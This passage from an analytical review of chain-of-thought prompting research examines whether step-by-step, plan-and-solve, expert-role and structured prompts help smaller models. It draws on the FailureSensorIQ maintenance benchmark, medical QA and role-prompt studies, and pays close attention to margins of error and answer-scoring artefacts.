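Sentence order made almost no difference, and shuffled three-word blocks still gave most of the benefit. Wang and Wei conclude that the answering model relies mainly on individual words and short phrases. Removing sentences that stated the answer had little effect, so they don't explain the benefit. Wikipedia passages on the same topic gave almost no gain, so the phrases had to come from reasoning about the question itself.

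Sequential calculation could still be what makes CoT work, even if shuffling the steps makes little difference, because Wang and Wei tested how a model reads finished reasoning, not how it writes it. The first model had already done any calculations in the right order before they shuffled the text, and the results were still there among the shuffled words. Shuffling also made little difference on hard competition mathematics, where the order of the steps clearly matters for finding a solution. One set-up scored 12.0% with the question alone, 70.7% with the full reasoning and 68.8% with its sentences shuffled.

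The large gains on MMLU-Pro are also compatible with the small ones on MMLU. Many MMLU-Pro questions need calculation, and Sprague and colleagues found that most of the benefit of CoT on this benchmark also came from questions with an equals sign. Kurtulush's models also started higher, at 69–82% on MMLU, while most of Wang and Wei's set-ups started at 28–63% on MMLU-Pro and had more room to improve.

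Some of the gain may come from another model's knowledge. Two of the set-ups had nearly the same accuracy without reasoning, about 28% on MMLU-Pro and 50.1% on MedQA, which suggests that the same model was answering in both. With reasoning, MedQA accuracy rose to 65.7% in one and 91.5% in the other. The most likely explanation is that a stronger model wrote the reasoning in the second set-up. A weak model can evidently use facts written down for it, but with ordinary CoT prompting it has to rely on what it already knows.

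Even the rise from 50.1% to 65.7% is hard to attribute to arithmetic, because MedQA questions rarely contain any. The gain more plausibly comes from recalling and combining facts about the patient's condition. The rule that only calculation benefits from CoT is therefore too strict for medicine, although it describes the general benchmarks well.

### The threshold of 100 billion parameters

In 2022, Wei and colleagues saw gains from CoT only in models of around 100B parameters or more, far larger than the 7B and 8B models that later gained some 60 points on GSM8K. They tested several model families, including Google's LaMDA from 422 million to 137B parameters and PaLM from 8B to 540B. When they compared the errors of PaLM 62B and PaLM 540B, they found that the larger model avoided many of the smaller one's missing steps and misunderstandings. From these results, it was reasonable to conclude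 that useful reasoning required a very large model.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the size at which CoT works keeps falling as developers train their models for it. An early sign of this came in 2021, when OpenAI researchers trained a 6B model on GSM8K. According to Kurtulush, the model solved 20.6% of the problems when they trained it to write out the steps, and 5.2% when they trained it to give only the answer.

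The broadest evidence comes from *Towards Reasoning Ability of Small Language Models* (Srivastava, Cao and Wang, 2025), which tested 72 models, most of them with fewer than about 30B parameters or compressed to run on less hardware. Qwen2.5 7B solved 91.8% of GSM8K, against 54.8% for Mistral 7B. The researchers attribute the difference to Qwen's 18 trillion tokens of training text and its more elaborate training afterwards. Even the 1.5B version of Qwen2.5 scored 70.0%, more than the 56.9% PaLM 540B reached with CoT in 2022. Newer models may have been trained on GSM8K problems, so the comparison could overstate the progress, but the margin is large for a model with less than a three-hundredth of the parameters.

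Srivastava and colleagues also compared prompts on GSM8K, and the direct prompt did as well as CoT or better. Their direct prompt did not stop the models from writing out their work, which many recent models do unasked, so this result need not contradict Kurtulush's gains of 60 points. These models still need to write out the steps, even though they no longer need the instruction to do so.

Most of these models don't need worked examples either. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, asked models from 0.5B to 72B to reason step by step, with or without examples in the prompt. When answers were scored correctly, prompts without examples matched or beat prompts with them in most cases, even for Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 3B. Examples had seemed to help at first, mostly because common testing software took the last number in a reply as the answer. This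 misread replies from models without examples, which put the answer in a box as the prompt had told them to.

Examples helped two weaker models, Llama 3.2 1B and the older Llama 2 7B. They had little effect on newer Qwen models, and replacing many of the words in the examples with "XXX" usually made little difference. The study shows that many small models can now write useful steps without a demonstration, but it does not show how much the steps themselves contributed, because every prompt asked for reasoning.

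Larger models still scored higher on ARC-Easy, a set of simpler science questions that depend mainly on factual recall. Qwen2.5 scored 62.5% at 0.5B, 87.6% at 1.5B and 96.0% at 7B. Srivastava and colleagues also tested how well models find errors in written reasoning. On medical questions, Qwen2.5 3B scored 7.8 out of 100, Llama 3.1 8B scored 12.7, and Qwen2.5 32B and Llama 3.1 70B both scored 19.9. A small model may therefore write plausible steps but be less able to notice when one is wrong.

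Larger models also seem to rely more on the steps they write. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* tested this by changing individual steps in a model's reasoning and checking whether the answer changed too. Answers depended more on the steps as model size increased, until the effect levelled off. This was mainly because larger models were better at the task, but size still made a difference on problems that the models had solved correctly before the change.

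Written reasoning can make small models less accurate. On HumanEval, a programming benchmark, CoT lowered Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy by 28.7 points but raised Qwen2.5 32B's by 23.2. Kurtulush does not explain the loss. Some 1B and 4B medical models also score lower with CoT. Ariel and colleagues found that whether larger or smaller models appear to gain more overall depends partly on how testers obtain the direct answers, those given without CoT.

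### Average accuracy and consistency

GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 PhD-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, is closer to specialist question answering than school arithmetic is. In the Wharton business school report *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked eight commercial models each question 25 times with a direct prompt and 25 times with the instruction "Think step by step".

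The five models without built-in reasoning all improved on average. Gemini 2.0 Flash gained the most, at 13.5 points, followed by Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 11.7. GPT-4o mini gained the least, at 4.4 points, which could be due to chance. The developers have not published the sizes of these models. Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mini were both sold as cheaper, faster models, so a model's place in the product range doesn't predict its gain.

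Written steps can make a model less consistent even when they raise its average accuracy. Meincke and colleagues also counted the questions that a model answered correctly in all 25 attempts. By this measure, Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved by 10.1 points, but Gemini 1.5 Pro fell by 17.2, even though its average accuracy had risen. A model's reasoning varies between attempts, and an occasional bad step can lead to a wrong answer on a question it would otherwise get right every time. The measure is strict, since a model with a 98% chance of success on each attempt has only about a 60% chance of getting all 25 right. Still, a maintenance team that asks the same routine question every week may care more about consistency than about slightly higher accuracy on hard questions.

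As in *ReasonLab*, the models with built-in reasoning gained little from CoT. It raised the averages of OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini by about three points and lowered that of Gemini 2.5 Flash by 3.3, while replies took 20–80% longer. Even the models without built-in reasoning often wrote a short chain of thought when given no instruction. Some of the measured benefit of CoT may therefore arise because telling a model not to explain itself makes its answers worse.

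### Problems that outgrow the examples

Worked examples can teach a model less than they appear to. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) demonstrated this in *Chain of Thoughtlessness?* with Blocksworld, a puzzle about rearranging blocks. In the simplest version, all the blocks start on the table and the goal is a single stack in a given order. The solver only has to find the bottom block and add the others one by one. The examples in the prompt showed stacks of 2 or 3 blocks, and the test problems had 3 to 20.

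GPT-4 solved 3.8% of 261 block-stacking problems with direct prompting and 5.0% with "Let's think step by step". Examples of the same kind of stacking, with the reasoning for each move, raised its accuracy to 59.3%. With more general examples, which explained why each move was allowed but started from arbitrary arrangements of blocks, accuracy was only 6.9%. Even with the most specific examples, accuracy fell steeply as the stacks grew taller than the ones in the prompt.

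Stechly and colleagues found the same decline when GPT-4 Turbo had to join the last letters of longer lists of words or simplify longer arithmetic expressions. On coin flips, however, accuracy stayed above 90% up to 30 flips. GPT-4 Turbo correctly answered all 118 single-digit calculations that could appear in the arithmetic expressions when asked them separately, so its failures there did not come from gaps in knowledge. Llama 3 8B also answered all 118 correctly. These models are from 2024, so the lengths at which they failed are probably out of date.

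The decline with length matters little for domain QA, where few questions require twenty steps that each depend on the last. The need for closely matching examples matters more. Worked examples about pump bearings might help with other pump questions but do little for power transformers, even if the same diagnostic procedure applies to both. An engineer who wants few-shot prompts to work across a whole plant may have to write separate examples for each type of equipment, and prompting then loses some of its advantage of needing almost no setup.

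## Did prompting let smaller models catch up on industrial maintenance questions?

Zero-shot prompts don't require separate examples for every machine. FailureSensorIQ, a maintenance benchmark that Constantinides and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, can be used to test how well they work. It includes results for five of Meta's Llama models. Some smaller models, when asked to reason, reached the scores that larger ones got by answering directly. But when both models get the same prompt, the gap narrows in one comparison and widens in another, and at least one of the direct-answer scores looks suspiciously low.

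### From ISO tables to exam questions

In condition-based maintenance, engineers use sensor readings to decide when a machine needs attention, so that they can repair it before it breaks down. They must know which readings reveal which failures, and the ISO tables behind the benchmark record these links. Each table has a row for each failure mode (a way the machine can fail), a column for each quantity a sensor can measure, and a tick wherever the reading helps to detect the failure. In a table for turbines, for example, the row for unbalance has a tick under power. Working out these links for a new machine takes a lot of data and expertise, and Constantinides and colleagues wanted to know whether a language model could supply them.

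A program turns the tables into questions without using a language model. To ask for the most relevant sensor, it combines one ticked sensor with unticked ones from the same row. To ask for the irrelevant sensor, it combines one unticked sensor with ticked ones. It then inserts the names into one of about ten wordings for that type of question. The number of questions per machine ranges from 152 for pumps to 544 for power transformers.

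One of the questions, slightly reworded here, is about a piston engine:

> Which sensor can reveal a blocked fuel filter?
> (A) flow of air
> (B) pressure in the exhaust
> (C) pressure in the cylinders
> (D) temperature of the engine
> (E) power output

The correct answer is B. OpenAI's o1 chose C and E, reasoning that a blocked filter lets less fuel into the cylinders, which lowers both cylinder pressure and engine power. Mistral Large chose B and E, and Llama 3.3 70B chose C. All three answers count as wrong. An engine short of fuel does lose power, but the answer key follows the ticks in the ISO table, so a model can reason sensibly and still miss the link recorded there.

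The questions are hard for people too. Four reliability engineers and an industrial data scientist took quizzes drawn from a sample of 80 questions. They had no reference documents and could answer "don't know". The three engineers who took both quizzes averaged 60.2%, and the best of them scored 66.2%. The data scientist scored 20.6% on one quiz and 43.2% on the other. These percentages are consistent with two 40-question quizzes scored without the "don't know" answers. Counting those answers as wrong would lower the engineers' average to about 56%. With so few people and questions, 60% is only a rough guide to expert performance. The engineers also agreed with one another only moderately, so some questions may have debatable answers.

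### Scores under three prompts

The CoT prompt used the trigger "Let me think step by step". The plan-and-solve prompt asked the model to gather relevant information and make a plan, and then to answer step by step with attention to common sense and logic. Constantinides and colleagues also tried an expert-framed and an inductive prompt, but neither gave any of the five models its highest score. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

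| | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 405B | Llama 4 Scout (109B) | Llama 4 Maverick (400B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 40.04 | 41.69 | 51.26 | 53.96 | 55.83 |
| CoT | 45.74 | 51.18 | 55.57 | 52.53 | 57.29 |
| Plan-and-solve | 46.46 | 50.36 | 54.89 | 55.46 | 56.47 |

The 70B model gained the most from CoT, at 9.5 points, followed by the 8B model at 5.7 and the 405B model at 4.3. CoT barely changed the scores of the two Llama 4 models, which are newer and use only 17B parameters per token. Maverick gained 1.5 points, and Scout lost 1.4. Asking for a plan made little difference compared with CoT, except for Scout, which scored 2.9 points higher with the plan.

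### Crossed and like-for-like comparisons

To support their claim, Constantinides and colleagues set each model's reasoning scores against the direct score of a stronger model. With each weaker model at its best prompt, the comparisons come out as follows:

| Weaker model with a reasoning prompt | Stronger model with direct prompting | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|
| 8B, plan-and-solve: 46.46% | 70B: 41.69% | +4.77 |
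| 70B, CoT: 51.18% | 405B: 51.26% | −0.08 |
| 405B, CoT: 55.57% | Maverick: 55.83% | −0.26 |
| Scout, plan-and-solve: 55.46% | Maverick: 55.83% | −0.37 |
| Maverick, CoT: 57.29% | o1: 60.40% | −3.11 |

The claim holds when only the smaller model gets the reasoning prompt and the larger one answers directly. The 8B model overtakes the 70B model, and three other models come within half a point of their targets. Only Maverick clearly falls short. The comparison between the 405B model and Maverick has little to do with size, though, because they have nearly the same number of parameters. The 8B model also catches up only with the 70B model. Even with a plan, it scores 4.8 points below the 405B model with direct prompting.

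The picture changes when both models get the same prompt:

| Like-for-like gap, in points | Direct | CoT | Plan-and-solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 405B minus 70B | 9.57 | 4.39 | 4.53 |
| 70B minus 8B | 1.65 | 5.44 | 3.90 |
| 405B minus 8B | 11.22 | 9.83 | 8.43 |

CoT removed about half of the gap between the 70B and 405B models, but it widened the gap between the 8B and 70B models because the 70B model gained more. The 8B model with CoT therefore beats the 70B model only if the 70B model answers without it. Between the 8B and 405B models, CoT removed about an eighth of the gap and plan-and-solve about a quarter.

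Letting each model use its best prompt hardly changes this. The 405B model leads the 70B model by 4.4 points, and the 70B model leads the 8B model by 4.7. The 8B model likely stays behind in part because it lacks the necessary knowledge, which further training can help with. In *Retrieval-based and Fine-tuned LLM Approaches for Industrial Asset Health Monitoring*, Damarla and Zhu (2026) found that further training raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5 7B on this benchmark well above what zero-shot or few-shot prompting achieved.

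### Which differences could be chance?

With 2,667 questions and an accuracy near 50%, the 95% margin of error for a single score is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 2,667) ≈ 1.9 points

either way. A difference between two scores has a margin of about 2.7 points, and a change in a gap, which involves four scores, has one of about 3.8.

| Result | Points | Margin | Larger than the margin? |
|---|---|---|---|
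| 70B gain from CoT | +9.5 | ±2.7 | yes |
| 8B gain from CoT | +5.7 | ±2.7 | yes |
| 405B gain from CoT | +4.3 | ±2.7 | yes |
| Maverick gain from CoT | +1.5 | ±2.7 | no |
| Scout loss from CoT | −1.4 | ±2.7 | no |
| 8B with a plan minus 70B direct | +4.8 | ±2.7 | yes |
| 70B with CoT minus 405B direct | −0.1 | ±2.7 | no |
| Change in the 405B–70B gap under CoT | −5.2 | ±3.8 | yes |
| Change in the 70B–8B gap under CoT | +3.8 | ±3.8 | borderline |
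| Change in the 405B–8B gap under CoT | −1.4 | ±3.8 | no |

So the gains of the three Llama 3 models and the narrowing of the gap between 70B and 405B are real for this set of questions. The 70B model with CoT tied with the 405B model with direct prompting, but a true difference of two points in either direction would also fit the data. The widening of the gap between 8B and 70B could just about be chance, but nothing in the results suggests that CoT helped the 8B model catch up.

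These margins treat the scores as independent. Because all the models answered the same questions, the true margins for differences between them are probably somewhat smaller. But many questions come from the same few tables, so the 2,667 questions provide less evidence than 2,667 independent ones would. The 70B model's direct accuracy ranged from 29% on steam turbines to 50% on piston engines, so testing ten other machines could have given noticeably different totals.

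### Were the direct scores too low?

The 70B model's direct score of 41.69% is surprisingly low. With the same prompt, Microsoft's phi-4, which has 14.7B parameters, scored 48.56%, and Google's Gemma 2 9B scored 43.98%. The 70B model even did worse than the 8B Llama on steam turbines and both types of gas turbine. This low score makes the 70B model's gain from CoT look large and its direct performance easier for the 8B model to match. If the 70B model had matched phi-4 under direct prompting, its gain would have been 2.6 points instead of 9.5, and the 8B model with a plan would have trailed it by two points.

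The wording of the direct prompt may be partly responsible. Constantinides and colleagues built their test on *PertEval* (2024), a toolkit whose standard prompt asks for the "correct option(s)" as a list. They deliberately did not tell the models whether a question had one correct answer or several. A model that picks the correct option and one more gets no credit. The model o1 did this on 11.2% of the questions, more than the largest gain from CoT in the study.

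The reasoning prompts may have raised accuracy partly by repairing such answers. A model that discusses each option in turn could be more likely to settle on one, or to write its answer in the required form. This is an inference, because the study does not break down the Llama models' errors by prompt. In *Code-Guided Reasoning for Small Language Models*, Biswas, Patel and colleagues (2026) test a method in which another model writes a short program for each question, and the program queries the small model several times. Their results include 500 questions from this benchmark. They similarly warn that a gain over the direct prompt can come from the extra queries or from repaired answer formats as well as from better reasoning. In one example, from a general science test, a small model answered "E" under direct prompting when the options ended at D.

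The study's direct prompt may also have asked for reasoning. The direct scores for the five Llama models match those on the public *FailureSensorIQ leaderboard*, where the prompt format asks for step-by-step reasoning before the answer. The organisers may have changed the format after testing these models. If they did not, the "direct" scores already include some written reasoning, and the measured gains reflect only different ways of asking for it.

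The way a model is tested can greatly change its score. IBM's Granite 3.3 8B has an accuracy of 25.83% in the study's main ranking, slightly below random picking, but 48.52% in an analysis of how certain the models were. According to an appendix, the researchers based the second figure on the probability the model gave to each option, instead of reading a written answer. They also used only questions about five of the ten machines: fans, steam turbines, compressors, electric motors and electric generators.

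The choice of machines does not explain the difference. The study also gives separate scores for each machine, so it is possible to work out how the written answers fared on the same five (accuracies in per cent):

| | Written answers, five machines | Option probabilities, five machines |
|---|---|---|
| Granite 3.3 8B | 26.6 | 48.5 |
| phi-4 (14.7B) | 48.3 | 56.4 |
| Mistral Large (123B) | 47.7 | 60.8 |
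| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.7 | 31.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40.7 | 34.4 |

Granite evidently stored far more knowledge than its written answers showed. The Llama models, however, scored lower when the researchers used their probabilities instead of their written answers. If the 70B model had stored the answers and only written them badly, its score should have risen, as Granite's did. The two procedures also used different prompts, so the comparison is imperfect, but it counts against the idea that CoT only fixed the format of the answers. The 70B model may have stored links between sensors and failures that it could not retrieve without first writing out its reasoning, much as Calderon and colleagues found with facts from Wikipedia.

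### Reworded questions

A model that knows an answer should still give it when the question looks different. Constantinides and colleagues tested this by shuffling the options, replacing the letters A, B, C with P, Q, R and having Llama 3.3 70B rephrase the questions. Their procedure also included a change of task, in which the model judges each option as true or false. All the models answered with direct prompts. The results for the three Llama 3 models, in per cent, were:

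| | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on the original questions | 40.04 | 41.69 | 51.26 |
| Correct on the reworded questions | 25.35 | 37.57 | 40.04 |
| Correct both times | 13.95 | 25.27 | 30.93 |

On the original questions, the 8B model was less than two points behind the 70B model, but it was more than 11 points behind in the share of questions answered correctly in both versions. The 8B model got about 14% right in both, only five points better than picking one option at random each time. Its successes on the two versions were also only loosely related. If they had been unrelated, it would have got 40.04% of 25.35%, or about 10%, right in both. The same calculation for the 70B model gives 16%, well below its actual 25%.

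The 70B model may have had a slight advantage because it wrote the new wordings. The true-or-false format is also stricter, since one misjudged option makes the whole answer wrong. In the reworded version, o1 chose extra options alongside the correct one on 23.6% of questions, about twice as often as before. Still, the large difference between the 8B and 70B models suggests that their nearly equal direct scores understate how much more knowledge the larger one has. The study reports no results for CoT or plan-and-solve on the reworded questions, so the 8B model's gain from planning may depend on the original wording.

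### Ten options instead of five

In another version, the researchers added wrong options until each question had ten, to make guessing harder. Accuracy fell sharply. The 405B model scored highest, at 10.69%, about what picking one option at random would achieve, and o1 fell from 60.40% to 5.74%.

The models usually chose several options, which counts as wrong, but this only partly explains their low scores. The 405B model picked 3.51 options on average and included the correct one 37.4% of the time, compared with 35.1% if it had picked that many at random. For o1, the figures were 41.4% and 37.2%.

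Constantinides and colleagues attribute the collapse to the difficulty of the longer lists. But it is strange that a model that picked the right sensor on 60% of the shorter questions almost never did better than chance at including it among three or four choices. An answer key that no longer matched the shuffled options would produce this pattern, though the published figures can't confirm that explanation. Either way, the test is weak evidence about model size, since an 8B model that DeepSeek had trained to reason scored 8.32%, above o1.

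### A structured prompt on the same questions

A later test dealt with some of the weaknesses of the direct prompt. Gliozzo, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Transduction is All You Need for Structured Data Workflows*, used the benchmark to test Agentics, a programming framework that gives a language model its input as labelled fields and requires a fixed form of output. Constantinides was one of the researchers. They gave each model the question and options together with fields such as the machine and the type of question. They also told it that exactly one option was true. The model had to return a letter, a confidence score and an explanation. The accuracies on all 2,667 questions were:

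| | Original prompt | Structured prompt | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 45.86% | 60.18% | 14.32 |
| Mistral Large (123B) | 50.09% | 58.41% | 8.32 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 41.69% | 50.73% | 9.04 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 51.26% | 52.90% | 1.64 |

On these questions, Qwen3-8B beats a 405B model by more than seven points with the same prompt and equals the average of the human experts. Most of this advantage probably comes from training, since Qwen3-8B is newer than the Llama 3 models and can write long reasoning before it answers. Its baseline score is also uncertain. The leaderboard lists it at 52.01%, slightly above the 405B model's direct score, which would make its gain eight points instead of 14.

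The two Llama models make a fairer comparison of sizes. With the structured prompt, the gap between them fell from 9.57 points to 2.17, which is within the margin of error and a closer like-for-like match than any CoT produced. But the structured prompt did little for the larger model. The 405B model scored 52.90% with it and 55.57% with ordinary CoT, so a plant that owned the 405B model would use CoT and keep a lead of more than four points over the smaller model.

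The 70B model gained 9.0 points from the structured prompt, almost as much as the 9.5 it gained from CoT. The structured prompt gave the models a form to fill in, with the letter first and the explanation last. If the 70B model followed that order, its explanation came too late to help with the answer, as in the 2022 experiment by Wei and colleagues that put the reasoning after the answer. Much of the benefit from CoT may therefore come from a clearer task, in particular from knowing that only one option is correct. The form's extra fields could also have helped, and Gliozzo and colleagues did not test the changes separately on this benchmark.

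Clearer instructions also seem to make the models less sensitive to wording. With the structured prompt, accuracy changed by less than 0.2% when only the option letters differed, and by 2.2–2.4% when the questions were rephrased as well. With the original prompts, accuracy had dropped by 5–20%.

Gliozzo and colleagues then used a program to search for a better prompt for the 70B model. The program generated candidates, tested them on 500 questions and kept the highest scorers. On 1,000 other questions, the best prompt reached 54%, which is above the 405B model's direct score and, given a margin of error of about three points, close to its CoT score. But the researchers report no such search for the 405B model, so this again compares a smaller model that has a carefully chosen prompt with a larger model without one.

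## Do expert-framed and inductive prompts beat the standard one?

Constantinides and colleagues also tried two prompts tailored to industrial questions. One was an instruction to think as a reliability engineer, and the other was an instruction to use inductive reasoning. Both did about as well as the plain step-by-step prompt with the larger Llama models, but clearly worse with the 8B model. These results are not a fair test of expert methods or induction, because each prompt is a single sentence with no engineering method and no examples to generalise from. Other researchers have tested more detailed prompts.

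### Labels and content

An expert-framed prompt may do no more than name a role. Language models have read a great deal of text by engineers, so the words "reliability engineer" could steer a model towards the right vocabulary and facts. But they can only bring out what the model has already stored. An expert-framed prompt can also describe a specialist's procedure. For the maintenance questions, an engineer might write these (invented) steps:

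> 1. State what the failure physically changes in the machine.
> 2. For each sensor, state whether it measures that change directly, through a side effect, or not at all.
> 3. Choose the sensor that measures the change most directly.

For the worn pump bearing, the steps lead from an unsteady shaft to the vibration sensor. A model could follow them even if the prompt didn't mention engineers.

Inductive reasoning means drawing a general rule from particular cases. A prompt can supply those cases. For example, it might begin with three solved questions in which a bent shaft, an unbalanced rotor and a loose coupling all show up in the vibration readings. The model would write a rule, such as "faults that disturb the rotation cause vibration", and apply it to the worn bearing. A zero-shot prompt supplies no cases, so a model told to reason inductively has to rely on whatever similar cases it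 can recall.

Including a procedure or a set of cases in the prompt can give a small model something it would not have produced on its own, but somebody has to write that material. Training a model on expert or inductive reasoning is a different method because it changes the model's parameters.

### From medical exams to machines

The wording of both maintenance prompts comes from medicine. Liévin, Hother and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models reason about medical questions?*, tried the standard trigger and 29 medical variations on InstructGPT, the 175B OpenAI model also known as text-davinci-002. They selected five triggers for a full comparison, and three of these have a close counterpart in the maintenance study:

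| Medical trigger | Maintenance trigger |
|---|---|
| "Let's think step by step" | "Let me think step by step" |
| "Let's think step by step like a medical expert" | "Let me think step by step as a reliability engineer" |
| "Let's use step by step inductive reasoning", followed by "given the medical nature of the question" | The same, with "domain specific" in place of "medical" |
| "Let's differentiate using step by step reasoning like a medical expert" | – |
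| "Let's derive the differential diagnosis" | – |

Constantinides and colleagues cite the medical study as their source for role-playing prompts. In the inductive trigger they changed only the adjective.

A differential diagnosis is a list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms, which a doctor then narrows down. The last trigger therefore names a specialist's procedure but doesn't spell out the steps.

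None of the four medical wordings did significantly better than "Let's think step by step". On two of the three benchmarks, asking for reasoning in any of these ways lowered accuracy (in per cent, with the standard deviation across the five triggers):

| | Direct | Average of the five triggers |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA-USMLE | 46.0 | 46.1 ± 0.7 |
| MedMCQA | 44.0 | 40.4 ± 2.2 |
| PubMedQA | 73.2 | 59.9 ± 3.5 |

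On MedQA, the five triggers' scores were so close that chance could explain the differences, since a score on 1,273 questions has a margin of error of about 2.7 points either way. A majority vote among the direct prompt and the five triggers reached 50.0%, so combining the prompts helped more than using any one of them.

Telling a model to think like a medical expert doesn't give it medical knowledge it lacks. A medical expert on the team read 50 of the model's chains of thought on MedQA. Of the 34 that led to a wrong answer, 25 showed wrong or insufficient knowledge and 29 contained a reasoning error.

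Liévin and colleagues later added open-weight models to their experiments. Llama 2 70B scored 62.5% on MedQA, above the pass mark of 60% and slightly ahead of Codex, a 175B OpenAI model that scored 60.2%. This was an early case of a smaller open-weight model matching a larger one on specialist questions. Both models were prompted with five worked examples that included written reasoning, so expert wording doesn't explain the result. Llama 2 was also a year newer, and it trailed Codex by about six points on MedMCQA. GPT-4 had already reached 86.1% on MedQA by then, so these scores are now of historical interest.

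### Scores on the maintenance questions

The three triggers produced these accuracies on the maintenance benchmark, in per cent:

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 405B | Llama 4 Scout | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 40.04 | 41.69 | 51.26 | 53.96 | 55.83 |
| Standard CoT | 45.74 | 51.18 | 55.57 | 52.53 | 57.29 |
| Expert | 42.11 | 50.96 | 55.38 | 53.06 | 56.96 |
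| Inductive | 40.27 | 49.46 | 53.17 | 54.22 | 56.88 |
| *Expert minus standard* | −3.63 | −0.22 | −0.19 | +0.53 | −0.33 |
| *Inductive minus standard* | −5.47 | −1.72 | −2.40 | +1.69 | −0.41 |

The margin of error for a difference between two scores is about 2.7 points, and only the two differences for the 8B model exceed it. The four larger models scored almost the same with the expert prompt as with the standard one. The inductive prompt may have slightly lowered the 405B model's score, but that could be chance.

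The 8B model gained 5.7 points from the standard trigger, 2.1 from the expert one and 0.2 from the inductive one. The tailored wording thus helped the weakest model least, and it widened the gap with the 70B model. When both models used the same prompt, the 70B model led by 1.7 points with direct prompting, 5.4 with the standard trigger, 8.9 with the expert one and 9.2 with the inductive one.

Whether the 8B model matches the 70B model's direct score also depends on the trigger's wording. The 8B model scores four points higher with the standard trigger, the same with the expert trigger, and 1.4 points lower with the inductive trigger. A company that had tried only the "engineer" version would have concluded that prompting an 8B model gained it very little.

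Constantinides and colleagues do not explain the drop. One guess is that the longer sentences led the 8B model to write about engineering or induction in general instead of comparing the options. Another is that they led it to select more than one option, which counts as wrong. The result comes from one 8B model and one wording of each kind of prompt, so it does not show that small models in general do worse with such prompts.

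Gliozzo and colleagues tested a structured prompt with no expert role on the same questions, and it helped the 70B model almost as much as CoT did. Telling a model something accurate about the task, such as that exactly one option is true, may help it more than assigning it an expert role.

### Eight roles and twenty models

Earlier studies disagreed about whether role prompts help. Khan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, note that some researchers had found gains from role-playing, while Han and Wang saw no improvement in 2024 when they combined CoT with the role of a "helpful mathematician". The 2026 study is much larger, covering five GPT models and 15 open-weight models of 2B to 14B parameters on seven benchmarks in arithmetic, everyday knowledge and reading comprehension.

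The expert-framed prompt tells the model that it is an expert in some profession and asks it to use that expertise to think step by step. The eight roles were mathematician, physicist, physician, scientist, literacy specialist, engineer, software developer and polymath. The role sentence could come before the question, after it, or partly before and partly after. Each open-weight model picked a suitable role from the list 100 times for each benchmark, and the researchers usually tested its two most frequent choices. In a second version, the models generated their own roles.

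The largest gain was on AQuA-RAT, the set of 254 multiple-choice algebra problems that Wang and colleagues had used for plan-and-solve. Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight Google model, scored 23.2% on it with the standard trigger and 67.3% with a role. On OpenBookQA, a set of basic science questions, the same model appears to have fallen from 85.4% to 51.4%, but neither change is good evidence about the effect of roles.

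### A 44-point gain in algebra

AQuA-RAT has five options per question, so 23.2% is close to the 20% expected from guessing. But with the same trigger, Gemma 3 12B solved 85.2% of GSM8K, where the answer is a number and guessing almost never works. The most likely explanation is that the scoring program misread many of the model's multiple-choice answers. According to Khan and colleagues, the program looked for the first text in the right form, such as a capital letter from A to E. A reply that begins "A train leaves the station" could therefore be scored as option A.

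The researchers do not discuss this possibility, but their other results support it. For MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, they added an instruction about the answer's format. With that instruction, Gemma 3 12B scored 85.7% on the algebra questions with the standard trigger and 86.6% with a role, so the role's gain fell from 44 points to less than one.

Models also scored far below random guessing with some role prompts. GPT-4o got 7.2% on a four-option reading test when prompted as a mathematician and 89.1% as a literacy specialist. Qwen2.5 14B solved 87.3% of GSM8K as a mathematician and 0.6% as a physicist. Assigning the physicist role does not remove a model's ability to do arithmetic, so something must have gone wrong with the replies or the scoring.

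On OpenBookQA, the 85.4% is the direct score, without any request for reasoning. With the standard trigger, Gemma 3 12B scored only 32.8%, so the role prompt's 51.4% was 18.6 points better than ordinary CoT. Two older Gemma models also lost 41 and 50 points with the trigger. It is more plausible that the program again misread the longer replies than that step-by-step reasoning makes these models so much worse at basic science.

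### The best of many prompts

The main results also favour role prompts because they show only the best combination of role and position for each model and benchmark, while direct prompting and standard CoT each had only one wording. For Gemma 3 12B on AQuA-RAT, the 67.3% came from the role of software developer, with the role sentence after the question. The six combinations for this model ranged from 48.4% to 67.3% and averaged 57.0%.

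Khan and colleagues report that their method beat the better of the two baselines in about two-thirds of cases. For most open-weight models, they compared at least six role prompts with these baselines. If six role prompts and two baselines were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, a role prompt would score highest 75% of the time. Winning two-thirds of the comparisons is therefore no evidence of an advantage. They did not run significance tests, and they advise caution about small gains on the smaller benchmarks.

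GSM8K results are less open to misreading because the answers are numbers. Even with the best role prompt, the 15 open-weight models gained a median of only 0.5 points over standard CoT, with individual changes ranging from −0.3 to +4.1. The largest gain and the only two losses were all among the 2B and 3B models, so smaller models show no sign of benefiting more.

Expert roles made little difference to factual accuracy. On TriviaQA, the benchmark in the study that depends most on factual knowledge, the median gain across all 20 models was 0.8 points. Mistral 7B lost 7.4 points and Gemma 3 12B gained 7.4, but most of the other changes were too small to distinguish from chance on 1,000 questions.

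### Does the role have to fit the question?

If role prompts worked by bringing out expertise, a mathematician should do best at algebra. Khan and colleagues conclude that this is the case overall, but the three small OpenAI models to which they gave all eight roles contradict it. Their best AQuA-RAT scores across the three positions were, in per cent:

| | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 nano | GPT-4o mini |
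|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CoT | 85.0 | 71.7 | 69.3 |
| Mathematician | 81.5 | 65.8 | 68.5 |
| Physician | 85.4 | 78.0 | 76.0 |
| Literacy specialist | 86.2 | 71.7 | 78.7 |

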